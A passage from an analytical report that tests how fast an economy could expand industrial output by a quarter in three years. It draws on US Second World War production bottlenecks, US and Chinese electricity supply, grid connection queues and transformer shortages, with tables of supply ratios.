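Machine tool output grew 6.5-fold in three years and then collapsed. The shortage ended because supply had grown and demand fell. A machine tool lasts for years, so a country that has equipped its arms plants needs far fewer new ones. The government also started fewer plants. From April 1942 nobody could expand a factory without the Board's approval, and new projects fell sharply after the middle of the year. Some shortages came back, and in 1944 naval rockets and heavy artillery shells were behind schedule because their makers couldn't get enough tools.

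An AI-directed buildout could end a tool shortage this way only if it stopped expanding at some point. A country that wanted only 25% more output could let tool orders fall once its factories were equipped, but one that meant to keep expanding would need more tools every year.

Machine tools also held back the next American rearmament, during the Korean War. TIME's *The Key to Rearmament* reported that toolmakers had nearly doubled their deliveries in a year and still had two years of orders to fill. They had to make the tools for their own expansion before they could supply anyone else. Their sales had also been poor for the previous five years, because the government had sold 300,000 surplus tools at 15 cents on the dollar after 1945.

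### Metals and the feasibility dispute

Metals became the main problem in 1942. In the first half of that year the armed services and other buyers placed more than $100 billion of war contracts, more than the economy had ever produced in a year, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history (1946). The worst shortage was of steel plate, and in July it led President Roosevelt to authorise Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, to cut the shipbuilding programme.

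Scores of production lines shut down that summer for lack of materials or components. Military orders carried priority ratings meant to send the most urgent ones to the front of the queue, but officials gave top ratings to more orders than the mills could fill, so a high rating no longer guaranteed steel.

Planners also took a more systematic approach, adding up everything the services wanted and comparing the total with what the economy could make. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, when the Board did this in January 1942, the year's programmes came to about $60 billion, against a feasible total of about $40 billion. The supply ratio for war production as a whole was therefore about 0.67. Industry beat the estimate by 10%, which would raise the ratio only to 0.73.

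The economist Simon Kuznets, who ran the research staff of the Board's Planning Committee, set out the problem in a memo that March. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) describes how Kuznets and Robert Nathan, the committee's chairman, tested the military's demands against estimates of national output and the labour force. In October, Nathan told the Board that the $115 billion programme for 1943 was impossible. The official history puts the excess at about $45 billion.

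General Brehon Somervell, the head of Army supply, was furious, according to HistoryNet. But after two weeks of argument, the military accepted that its targets shouldn't far exceed what industry could produce. The Army had already been cutting its 1942 supply programme, which fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered.

The Planning Committee argued that an impossible target throws production out of balance, because manufacturers run ahead on the easy items and fall behind on the hard ones that have to go with them. Some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months while escort vessels, which the Navy urgently needed against submarines, went without steel.

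The same thing could happen in the invented country with 90 transformers and 100 planned factories, each needing two. If builders sent one transformer to each of 90 sites, no factory could open. The supply ratio of 0.45 is therefore the largest share of the planned factories that the country can build, and it can reach that share only if someone concentrates the transformers on 45 sites.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

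The Board responded by rationing steel, copper and aluminium, and used those rations to steer the rest of the economy. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, the Army, Navy and other large claimants told the Board how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each claimant an allotment. Claimants divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares down to subcontractors, and each order to a mill carried an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket. A claimant that got less steel than it wanted had to shrink its programme, which also reduced its demand for labour and for materials outside the plan.

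For the last quarter of 1943, claimants asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the mills could supply about 15.4 million. The Board allotted about 85% of the amount requested.

Many historians have credited the plan with the jump in munitions output in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, one of whom had earlier agreed with them, argue that the plan came too late to have caused the jump. It became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and gave way to decline after December 1943, but did not speed up when the plan took effect. Metal also seems to have been fairly plentiful by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October, both because orders fell, and in the third quarter claimant agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon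 steel they had received.

The monthly figures are convincing evidence about the rationing system but weaker evidence about the feasibility dispute, because the military began cutting its targets in 1942, while output was still climbing steeply. They also help date the end of the metals shortage to around mid-1943.

### Components and labour

Rationing metal did little to relieve shortages of components. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still lack valves or motors. In February 1943 the Board began to collect production schedules for critical components, and every order for the scarcest ones needed its approval.

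Even so, the output of a complicated product depended on whichever part was scarcest that month. Engine makers were short of crankshafts in early 1944, but by the end of the year their main problems were cylinder castings and oil and water pumps. One manufacturer made most of the pumps and couldn't expand enough to supply everyone. Castings were late partly because foundries couldn't find skilled workers.

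Labour became the ultimate limit in the autumn of 1943, according to *Allocating Labor Supply*, the official history's chapter on the subject. Unemployment had fallen from about 9 million in July 1940 to 780,000, about as low as it could go. The number of women in the labour force had risen by almost 5 million, and the average factory week was about eight hours longer than before the war. Officials went door to door looking for more workers and found hardly any.

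The War Production Board thought the country still had enough workers overall, but that there were shortages in particular skills, plants and towns. Shortages were worst on the Pacific coast because the armed services had placed so many aircraft and shipbuilding contracts there. Many workers there also left quickly, often because of poor housing. Boeing's Seattle plant employed a total of 250,000 people between June 1940 and June 1943, but had only 39,000 workers at the end of that period.

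### How much a demand shock speeds up production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, compares production growth before and after several sudden rises in demand. A figure of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
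|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | about 1.7 |

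Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the cases most like robots. They think this could be pessimistic, because demand for capable robots could be much larger than any of these shocks, or optimistic, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. They also assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, so the table doesn't include what AI planning would add.

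All six rates are far above the 7.7% a year of the reference case, but each covers a single product that could draw workers and materials from everything else. Growth in total output is the closest wartime equivalent to the reference case. In the estimates by the economist John Kendrick that Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, American GDP rose by 41% between 1940 and 1943, from $135.4 billion to $190.7 billion in 1943 prices. National security spending rose by $77.4 billion over the same period while GDP rose by only $55.3 billion, so the rest of the economy must have shrunk by about $22 billion. On these figures, about 70% of the increase in the war effort came from growth and 30% from shrinking the rest of the economy. The split is rough, because wartime prices are a poor guide to what goods were worth.

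### How far the comparison holds

Much of that growth came from people who had been out of work. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that munitions output grew faster in months when more workers were unemployed. A country near full employment would start closer to where the United States was in 1943 than in 1940, and could run short of labour much earlier. But the armed forces were still taking about 400,000 people a month in late 1943, and a peacetime buildout wouldn't lose workers that way.

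The country also had factories it could convert, though this took longer than is commonly thought. Car makers switched fully to war production only in 1942 and didn't contribute much to aircraft output until 1943, according to Tassava's economic history of the war. The government helped by issuing about 350 orders that limited or banned particular products, mostly civilian ones, and by paying for most of the new plants. Without such powers, a buildout would have to outbid civilian buyers for the same inputs.

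Switching factories to modern products would probably be harder than it was in the 1940s. Reed and colleagues thought in 1984 that more complex weapons and more specialised factories would slow conversion, and that the United States had come to depend more on imported energy, materials and manufactured goods. Some wartime products were complex too. Each B-29 bomber needed hundreds of small electric motors, which is one reason components were so troublesome.

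The wartime record might mislead most about electricity. Generation rose from about 130 billion kilowatt-hours in 1939 to 231 billion in 1944, and the War Production Board reported no important shortage of power that year. Domestic mines were producing record amounts of coal. Cuts in aluminium production freed some electricity, year-round daylight saving avoided the need for about a million kilowatts of new capacity, and utilities put off maintenance. Small distribution transformers and meters did run short, so the Board rationed some new connections even though there was enough power. A country that can't add generation as quickly could run short of electricity.

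### What better planning could have changed

Better planning could have prevented a lot of waste. The government built factories that it could not staff or supply with materials, using up steel and labour that other projects needed. It converted locomotive plants to make tanks when the country needed locomotives more. It could also have placed more contracts in areas with spare workers. An AI system that tracked every order, stock and delivery date would be well suited to catching such mistakes. It could also supply information that planners in 1942 lacked, such as how much metal went into each product.

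Many people had been predicting a general labour shortage since early 1942, but officials had no working procedures for dealing with it when it came. While workers were still plentiful, it was hard to get anyone to consider steps that would have helped. By the time the shortage was obvious, many people thought the worst of the war was over.

It is uncertain how much these problems delayed production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the delay in munitions output may just have been the time it takes to build things, and that high profits did much to coordinate production. If they are right, even excellent planning would have made output peak only slightly sooner. Some of the delay also came from learning. Output per munitions worker rose almost eightfold between September 1940 and September 1943, as factories settled into long production runs and new workers gained experience. Experienced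 aircraft workers spent much of their time in 1942 teaching recruits, and AI guidance might shorten that training.

Even with good planning, machine tools had to come before plants, and plants before weapons. Most of the weapons in use in 1942 came from plants that opened in 1941 with machine tools ordered in late 1940, according to TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite huge government spending. Reed and colleagues conclude that good plans can shorten lead times but not eliminate them. In both the Second World War and the Korean War, the United States took two to four years to reach peak production, so a three-year target would leave little time to recover from ordering the wrong things first.

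## Electricity generation

During the Second World War, American power plants kept up with industry by adding about 100 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 100 billion kilowatt-hours, to their yearly output between 1939 and 1944. The reference case would need more than twice that increase in the United States within three years, and about 16 times as much in China.

### What the reference case needs

In the simplest estimate, 25% more industrial output takes 25% more electricity. If American industry uses about 1,000 TWh a year, it would need another 250 TWh a year, which is the output of about 28.5 GW of power plants running constantly.

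The actual figure is slightly higher. Industry bought 1,042 TWh in 2025, according to *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. A quarter of that is 261 TWh, or about 30 GW of constant supply. Some electricity is lost on the way to users. Total consumption in EIA's *Use of electricity* was 4,200 TWh, about 5% less than power plants generated, so plants would have to generate about 275 TWh of additional electricity to deliver the 261 TWh.

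The estimate also depends on what counts as industry. Factories buy about 71% of the electricity in EIA's industrial category, mines buy 13%, and builders and farms buy the rest. Counting only factories and mines would lower the estimate from 261 TWh to about 220. The 261 TWh also leaves out electricity that companies generate for their own use, as many paper and lumber mills do. Including all of it would raise the estimate to about 295 TWh.

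China's secondary sector (industry and construction) used 6,637 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Industry makes up 99% of the sector's use in the National Energy Administration's (国家能源局) *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Chinese industry therefore used about 6,580 TWh, and a 25% increase would require about 1,640 TWh more per year, or 188 GW of constant supply.

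The growth figures in the table come from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), S&P Global, and 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026), which reports a forecast by the China Electricity Council, an industry body. The American figures are for generation and the Chinese ones for consumption.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial use, 2025 | 1,042 TWh | 6,580 TWh |
| Industry's share of all electricity use | 26% | 63% |
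| Extra use in the reference case | 261 TWh | 1,640 TWh |
| Growth in total electricity, 2025 | 116 TWh | 494 TWh |
| Expected growth, 2026 | 114 TWh | about 430 TWh |

China is adding about four times as much electricity a year as the United States, but it would need to add more than six times as much as the United States in total to reach the reference case. If growth continued at these rates and all of it went to industry, the United States would reach the target in 2.4 years and China in about 3.5.

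Users outside industry take a large part of the growth in electricity supply. American electricity sales rose by 83 TWh in 2025, but only 8 TWh went to industry. In China, industry took about 70% of the growth in the first ten months of 2026. The low American share is weak evidence of a shortage, because American industry wasn't trying to expand quickly.

The electricity needed would also depend on the kind of factory built. High-tech and equipment manufacturing uses only 19% of China's industrial electricity, so a buildout concentrated on machinery would need much less than one that expanded every industry equally. But making the metal for the new machines would take a lot of power.

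### Capacity and delivered energy

News about power plants usually gives their capacity, which is the most they can produce. Their average output over a year can be much lower. For example, American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). This included 43.4 GW of solar farms and 24 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. EIA's figures for output and capacity imply that American solar farms average about a quarter of their capacity over a year, and wind farms a little over a third. If the planned gas plants ran half the time, all 86 GW would supply an average of about 18 GW, or 160 TWh a year.

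Some of that capacity is also late. By November, EIA's outlook implied that the country would add about 31 GW of solar in 2026, below the 43.4 GW developers had planned in February.

The Chinese figures below come from subtracting successive totals in Mysteel's *FLASH* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026), two reports of official statistics. They are approximate because the published totals are rounded.

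| Capacity added (GW) | US, 2025 | US, planned for 2026 | China, 2025 | China, January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27 | 43 | 314 | 130 |
| Wind | under 6 | 12 | 115–120 | 70 |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydro and other | about 5 | 6 | about 110 | 70 |
| Batteries | 15 | 24 | listed separately | listed separately |
| Total | 53 | 86 | 540 | 270 |

China added only about half as much solar in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier, but it was still building far more than the United States, and more than its own users needed. By October its generating capacity had grown 10.9% in a year, while electricity use in the first ten months rose only 3.7%. The average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours in those ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier.

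That decline comes partly from the growing share of solar and wind, which run for fewer hours than coal plants, and partly from curtailment, when grid operators switch off solar and wind farms because the grid can't use or move their output. Factories can use curtailed electricity only if lines or storage can get it to them. China has been building both, and by the end of 2025 it had 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, more than 100 GW of batteries and other new storage, and 66 GW of pumped hydro, which stores energy by pumping water uphill.

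### How quickly each source could grow

A gas turbine ordered today could arrive too late for the reference case. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By the end of September the company had 122 GW of orders and reservations, and it expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026).

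Its main competitors have long queues too. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in June (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). In three months it took orders for 15 GW and shipped 6 GW. At that shipping rate, clearing the existing orders would take almost three years, which fits the lead times of three years or more that the company quotes. Mitsubishi had 35 GW of orders for its large turbines and plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

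American industry could get the whole 275 TWh from about 37 GW of gas plants running 85% of the time. That is a sixth of the three companies' combined backlog of 226 GW, so manufacturers probably already have orders for enough turbines, but those orders came from other customers around the world. A government could redirect some of the turbines, much as the War Production Board redirected steel, or factories could pay other buyers for their places in the queue.

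Increasing turbine production takes time because manufacturers depend on a few specialised suppliers. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine are nickel-alloy castings that few foundries can make, and those foundries also supply jet-engine makers. The rotors need very large steel forgings. A manufacturer that doubles its assembly space can build few extra turbines until these suppliers expand as well.

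Suppliers have good reasons to invest. Siemens Energy expects high demand for gas turbines to last, possibly through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The shortage has also drawn the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia back to the U.S. market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

Solar farms with batteries are the quickest large source of new electricity supply in the United States. Developers can often build one in a year or two once they have permits and a grid connection. Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar* reports that 207 large solar projects and 95 battery projects opened in the first half of 2026, compared with three combined-cycle gas plants, an efficient type that also uses the turbine's waste heat. It predicts that the main wave of new gas plants will take another few years.

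Meeting the American need with solar alone would take about 125 GW of panels, roughly four-fifths of the country's solar capacity at the end of 2025. Factories that run at night would also need storage or another source of power. Battery capacity reached nearly 52 GW in June 2026, and operators plan to add 54 GW more by the end of 2028, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). Batteries can move solar power from the afternoon to the evening, but existing gas plants would still have to cover long cloudy or windless periods.

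Coal could help in both countries, mostly through existing plants. American power companies plan to retire 13 GW of coal plants by the end of 2027. EIA's forecast implies that US coal-fired generation will fall from about 750 TWh in 2025 to about 690 TWh in 2027. Keeping it at the 2025 level would provide about 60 TWh more in 2027 than forecast, which is more than a fifth of what the reference case needs.

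China could gain much more by running its coal plants for longer. It should have about 1,330 GW of them by the end of 2026, and they typically run for about half the hours in a year. If each ran for 500 more hours a year, they would produce another 665 TWh, or 40% of the Chinese need. This would require more coal and cause more pollution, but the country wouldn't have to wait for new equipment. China is also still building coal plants. Its thermal capacity, most of it coal, reached 1,510 GW in October 2025, up 6% in a year, according to Mysteel.

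Nuclear power would not contribute much within three years. A reactor usually takes at least five years to build, even in China, so only reactors already under construction or closed ones that can be restarted would help.

The last option is for users to generate electricity on their own sites. Holbrook and colleagues report 75 GW of firm orders for on-site equipment, which is more than twice the constant supply that American industry would need. Most of this equipment is for data centres, but it would still help factories if it reduced what data centres took from the grid. A factory that needs heat could also use the waste heat from its generators, as many paper mills do. On-site generation can still face delays because the generators need fuel, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

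### Whether the United States is short of power

OpenAI warned the White House in October 2025 that the United States was falling behind China in electricity, and called for 100 GW of new capacity a year. The Department of Energy had warned in July that blackouts could become 100 times more common by 2030 if the country kept closing reliable power plants without replacing them.

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that December that the power problem was overstated. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running an AI data centre, so its owner can afford expensive sources such as on-site gas generators or solar panels with batteries. Data centres could also reduce their use during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. Works in Progress also doubts that generation is the problem and blames grid connections instead.

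Monthly sales figures partly support the sceptics, because they suggest that much of the American power system is idle for much of the year. Americans bought 408 TWh of electricity in July 2025 but only 302 TWh in April 2026. If power plants delivered electricity at the July rate all year, they would supply about 740 TWh more than they did in 2025, almost three times the extra electricity that American industry would need. They couldn't sustain that rate, since operators use the quieter months for maintenance and solar farms produce less in winter.

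The warnings are more convincing for the hottest hours, when little generating capacity is idle. A factory that runs constantly adds to demand in those hours too. New batteries can help, and so can factories that agree to stop for a few hours at a time. A machine shop could probably do that easily, but a glass furnace would be harder to stop because it has to stay hot.

Slow connections have also reduced demand. Utility Dive reported that in late 2025 the EIA cut its forecast of generation growth in 2026 from 3% to 1.7%, mainly because large users in Texas and elsewhere were connecting more slowly than expected. The cut suggests that some customers were waiting for connections rather than for new power plants. By November 2026, the EIA had raised its forecast to 2.7%, partly because of a hot summer.

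Epoch AI's argument depends on customers being able to pay, and many factories can't pay as much as data centres. Suppose getting power quickly adds $50 per megawatt-hour, or about $440,000 a year for a user that draws one megawatt continuously. An AI data centre has tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips and buildings for each megawatt, so it would lose far more by leaving them idle. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so its costs would rise by $700 a tonne, roughly a quarter of aluminium's typical price in recent years. The smelter would probably close or move abroad.

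Most machinery factories use much less electricity per dollar of sales and could pay the extra $50. They could pay still more if a buildout raised machine prices, as Binder expects. Other buyers are also managing to compete for turbines. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, yet data centre operators are only 20% of its roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Data centres may, however, account for more than 20% of the capacity.

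### Supply ratios

The table gives a cautious and a favourable estimate of each country's supply ratio after three years. All the figures except the ratios are in TWh a year.

| | US, cautious | US, favourable | China, cautious | China, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New solar | 205 | 265 | 515 | 1,035 |
| New wind | 95 | 95 | 505 | 700 |
| New coal, gas, nuclear and hydro | 80 | 80 | 755 | 980 |
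| Change at existing coal plants | −60 | 0 | 0 | 665 |
| Growth in other users' demand | −240 | −150 | −770 | −350 |
| Left for industry | 80 | 290 | 1,005 | 3,030 |
| Industry's need | 275 | 275 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| Supply ratio | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The cautious American estimate assumes that developers keep adding 31 GW of solar a year and that other users' demand grows as fast as it did in 2025. The favourable estimate assumes that they add 40 GW of solar a year, as EIA expects for 2027, and that other users' demand grows at the slower rate of the year to June 2026. Both assume that developers add 10 GW of wind and 6 GW of gas a year.

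The cautious estimate for China assumes that building continues at the average rate of January–October 2026, and the favourable one assumes that it continues at the record rate of 2025. Both assume that each gigawatt of capacity generates 1.1 TWh a year if it is solar, 2 TWh if it is wind and 3 TWh if it is another type of new plant.

The midpoints are about 0.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China. The Chinese figure is safer because the cautious estimate assumes existing coal plants run no more than they do now. A government pursuing a rapid buildout would probably run them more, and an extra 500 hours a year from each plant would raise the cautious ratio to about 1.

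The American ratio could easily be wrong in either direction. Faster growth in data centres would leave less electricity for factories, and EIA's solar forecast for 2027 may be too high, as developers' plans for 2026 were. The ratio would be higher if factories could stop during peak hours, because existing gas plants could then supply much more of their electricity during the rest of the year. At a ratio of 0.7, electricity would limit the rise in American industrial output to about 17% if factories couldn't use less power per unit of output and no other input ran short first.

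## Grid connections and transformers

Many new power plants and factories in the United States can't connect to the grid as soon as they are ready, a delay that the electricity estimates don't include. A connection requires permission, which often takes years of studies, and equipment such as transformers, which manufacturers can take years to deliver.

### How a power plant or factory connects to the grid

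A power plant developer first applies to the grid operator, which adds the project to its interconnection queue. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new plant running to see whether any line or substation would overload. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that these studies establish which upgrades the grid needs and who pays for them. Some developers withdraw because an upgrade is expensive, and the operator may then have to repeat the studies for everyone else. Those who stay sign an interconnection agreement, order equipment, build and test the plant, and switch on the connection.

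A factory or data centre goes through a separate process, usually run by the local utility, which checks whether nearby lines and substations can carry the new load and whether the region has enough generation. A small workshop may need only a short line and a small transformer, but a chip plant drawing 200 MW needs its own substation. In June 2026, the Texas queue for large users held 438 GW of requests, almost 90% of it from data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Much of that demand is probably not real, but factories still have to wait while engineers sort through it.

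### The queue for power plants

US grid connection queues held 2,061 GW of proposed power plants and batteries at the end of 2025, according to Berkeley Lab data reported by the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year earlier and about a fifth below the 2023 peak. The typical project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years, and the typical wait to start operating was more than five years.

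Most of these projects are never built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and 75% had been withdrawn. Even when developers have signed an agreement, they later withdraw more than 40% of the capacity it covers.

Withdrawals exceeded 750 GW in 2025. Reforms may explain some of them, but Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* also cites changes in tax law and deadlines that happened to fall late in the year. A shorter queue is therefore weak evidence of a faster process. Waiting times are better evidence, and they have begun to fall. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median wait of 4.8 years for projects that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025. Developers who withdrew did so after 21 months, down from 35 the year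 before.

A project that applied today would probably still miss a three-year deadline. But about 536 GW of the queued capacity already had a draft or signed agreement at the end of 2025. Excluding batteries and assuming 40% of the rest drops out, about 220 GW would remain. At typical output for each kind of plant, that would supply roughly 580 TWh a year. American industry's extra 275 TWh and the growth in other users' demand total 425 to 515 TWh. These agreements would give a supply ratio of 1.1 to 1.4 if developers could build all the remaining plants in time.

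So the queue is unlikely to be the first limit nationally, though it could easily be in one region. The Texas grid, for example, is largely separate from its neighbours, so spare agreements there can't help a factory in Ohio.

### Federal and regional reforms

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, changed the rules for connecting power plants to the grid in 2023. Most operators now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready to build, instead of taking applications one at a time. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, stopped accepting applications in 2022 to clear its backlog. Its queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Some of that drop was only administrative, because PJM made older applicants reapply. More than 200 GW of projects then qualified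 for the first group under the new rules.

In November 2026 FERC also approved quicker studies for about 125 GW of projects in the central United States (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). Some operators have added fast tracks for urgently needed plants. In October PJM approved 2.1 GW this way, made up of two battery projects and a gas plant expansion (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). PJM expects them to be running by mid-2029, so even a fast-tracked project can take almost three years.

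Texas connects power plants sooner because it doesn't make them wait for every upgrade to the wider grid, and its operator reduces their output when lines are full. Projects there that reached construction in 2025 had taken 2.9 years on average, compared with more than seven in California and New York, according to Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. A bill summarised by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would require other regional operators to offer a similar option.

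Reform for large users is at an earlier stage, so a factory applying now can't count on it. In June 2026 FERC told six regional operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres, factories and other large users. The orders themselves didn't change any rules (Foley & Lardner, a law firm, in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). PJM responded in November with a plan to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A month earlier, FERC had rejected most of a previous PJM plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

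### Why large transformers take so long

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has two copper windings around a steel core. Current in the first winding magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the second winding. If the second winding has ten times as many turns, it delivers ten times the voltage and a tenth of the current. Power lines lose energy in proportion to the square of the current, so cutting the current to a tenth cuts the loss in the same line to a hundredth. Power plants therefore use large transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, and substations use others to lower it near users.

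Manufacturers build most large transformers to order because sites differ in voltage, cooling, available space and the surges the equipment must survive. Each order needs its own engineering, so manufacturers gain little from mass production.

A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. The magnetic field in an American transformer reverses 120 times a second, and ordinary steel would waste much more energy as heat. Only one American mill makes grain-oriented steel, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). New transformer factories would have to share that mill's output or import steel and finished cores.

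Reported lead times for transformers differ partly because transformers differ in size. Tuddenham reports that lead times have risen from about six months to more than two years, and the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 years. Large power transformers may take up to four years to arrive, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. High-voltage direct-current cables also take more than two years, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

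Demand has grown much faster than manufacturers expected. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that demand for the transformers that connect power plants rose 274% between 2019 and 2025 (Dunlop 2026, *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*). Demand for substation transformers rose 116%, and prices have gone up by roughly 80% in five years.

The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers and half of its smaller distribution transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Mexico supplies 34% of imports by value and already sends about 95% of its transformer exports to the United States, so American buyers couldn't get many more transformers by outbidding Mexico's other customers.

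New factories will help, but mostly late in a three-year buildout. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy is spending $528 million on a Mississippi plant that will begin production in 2029. The company also plans a factory for larger units in Virginia, due to open in 2028. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* reports that Siemens Energy is converting a gas turbine plant to make large transformers. Buyers also wait years for turbines, and the converted factory space could have helped ease that shortage instead.

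### The Johns Hopkins study

Yao and Dvorkin (2026) give the most detailed estimate of a future shortage in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They estimate how much grid equipment the United States will need each year to 2030, and how much manufacturers could make from the metals available. The equipment includes transformers, electric car chargers, backup power units for data centres, and the inverters and converters that connect solar farms, wind farms and batteries to the grid. They measure capacity in gigavolt-amperes (GVA). One GVA of equipment can carry roughly 1 GW.

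Their stock-and-flow model follows equipment from installation to failure:

installations in a year = capacity for new plants and users + replacements for failed equipment

The share of equipment that has failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

Here α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. With the study's main values for transformers, 31% fail within 40 years. For data centre backup units, 65% fail within ten years.

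The need for new equipment depends on how much generation and load the country adds. Each gigawatt of new generation requires 5.67 GVA of transformers, because electricity passes through several on its way to users. Of this, 1.1 GVA is at the power plant, 2.25 GVA is on the transmission network and 2.32 GVA is on local networks.

Yao and Dvorkin then use product documents and published inventories to work out the metal in each kind of equipment.

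| Equipment | Steel (tonnes per GVA) | Copper (tonnes per GVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformers | 1,030 | 66 |
| Data centre transformers | 446 | 280 |
| Solar inverters | 2,640 | 370 |
| Converters for new wind turbines | 1,102 | 519 |
| Battery converters | 371 | 31 |
| Data centre backup power | 442 | 70 |

The estimate of metal supply is based on input-output tables that cover many countries. The tables have no entry for grid equipment, so the estimate assigns it 4.6% of the materials for a broader category, electrical machinery. That share comes from American manufacturing surveys. The dollar amounts are then converted into tonnes using trade data.

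Finally, an optimisation model allocates the metal to supply matching amounts of all types of equipment, with transformers given priority when that isn't possible.

Electricity demand grows 1.8% a year in the baseline scenario and 2.8% a year in the high-growth scenario, which also includes more data centres and electric cars. The table shows the shortages in 2030.

| Scenario | Shortage of all equipment | Shortage of ordinary transformers |
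|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120.3 GVA (16.0%) | none |
| High growth | 269.6 GVA (28.5%) | 107.3 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth, shorter equipment lifetimes | 274.1 GVA (28.6%) | 92.7 GVA (12.6%) |
| High growth, trade disruption | 342.6 GVA (36.2%) | 184.7 GVA (25.0%) |
| High growth, better use of transformers | 193.9 GVA (22.3%) | 33.4 GVA (5.0%) |

The trade disruption removes 70% of the materials from countries that Yao and Dvorkin consider less predictable partners. Better use of transformers means adjusting their limits to the temperature and load. The study assumes this would reduce the number needed by 10%.

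Copper runs out first, in 2027, in both growth scenarios. By 2030 the high-growth scenario also uses 97% of the available steel and 93% of the nickel. Giving equipment makers 6.75% more copper reduces the shortage only from 28.5% to 26.0%, because steel then becomes the limit.

Tuddenham's account of the published version gives different shortages, almost 15% for transformers and 30% for other critical equipment. But in the preprint, the shortage is 28.5% for all equipment together and about 78% for everything except ordinary transformers. The 16% and 36% that Tuddenham gives for other equipment under modest growth and trade disruption also match the preprint's totals. The article probably mislabelled the totals as figures for other equipment, so 30% is probably not the shortage of inverters and converters.

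### Whether copper is really the limit

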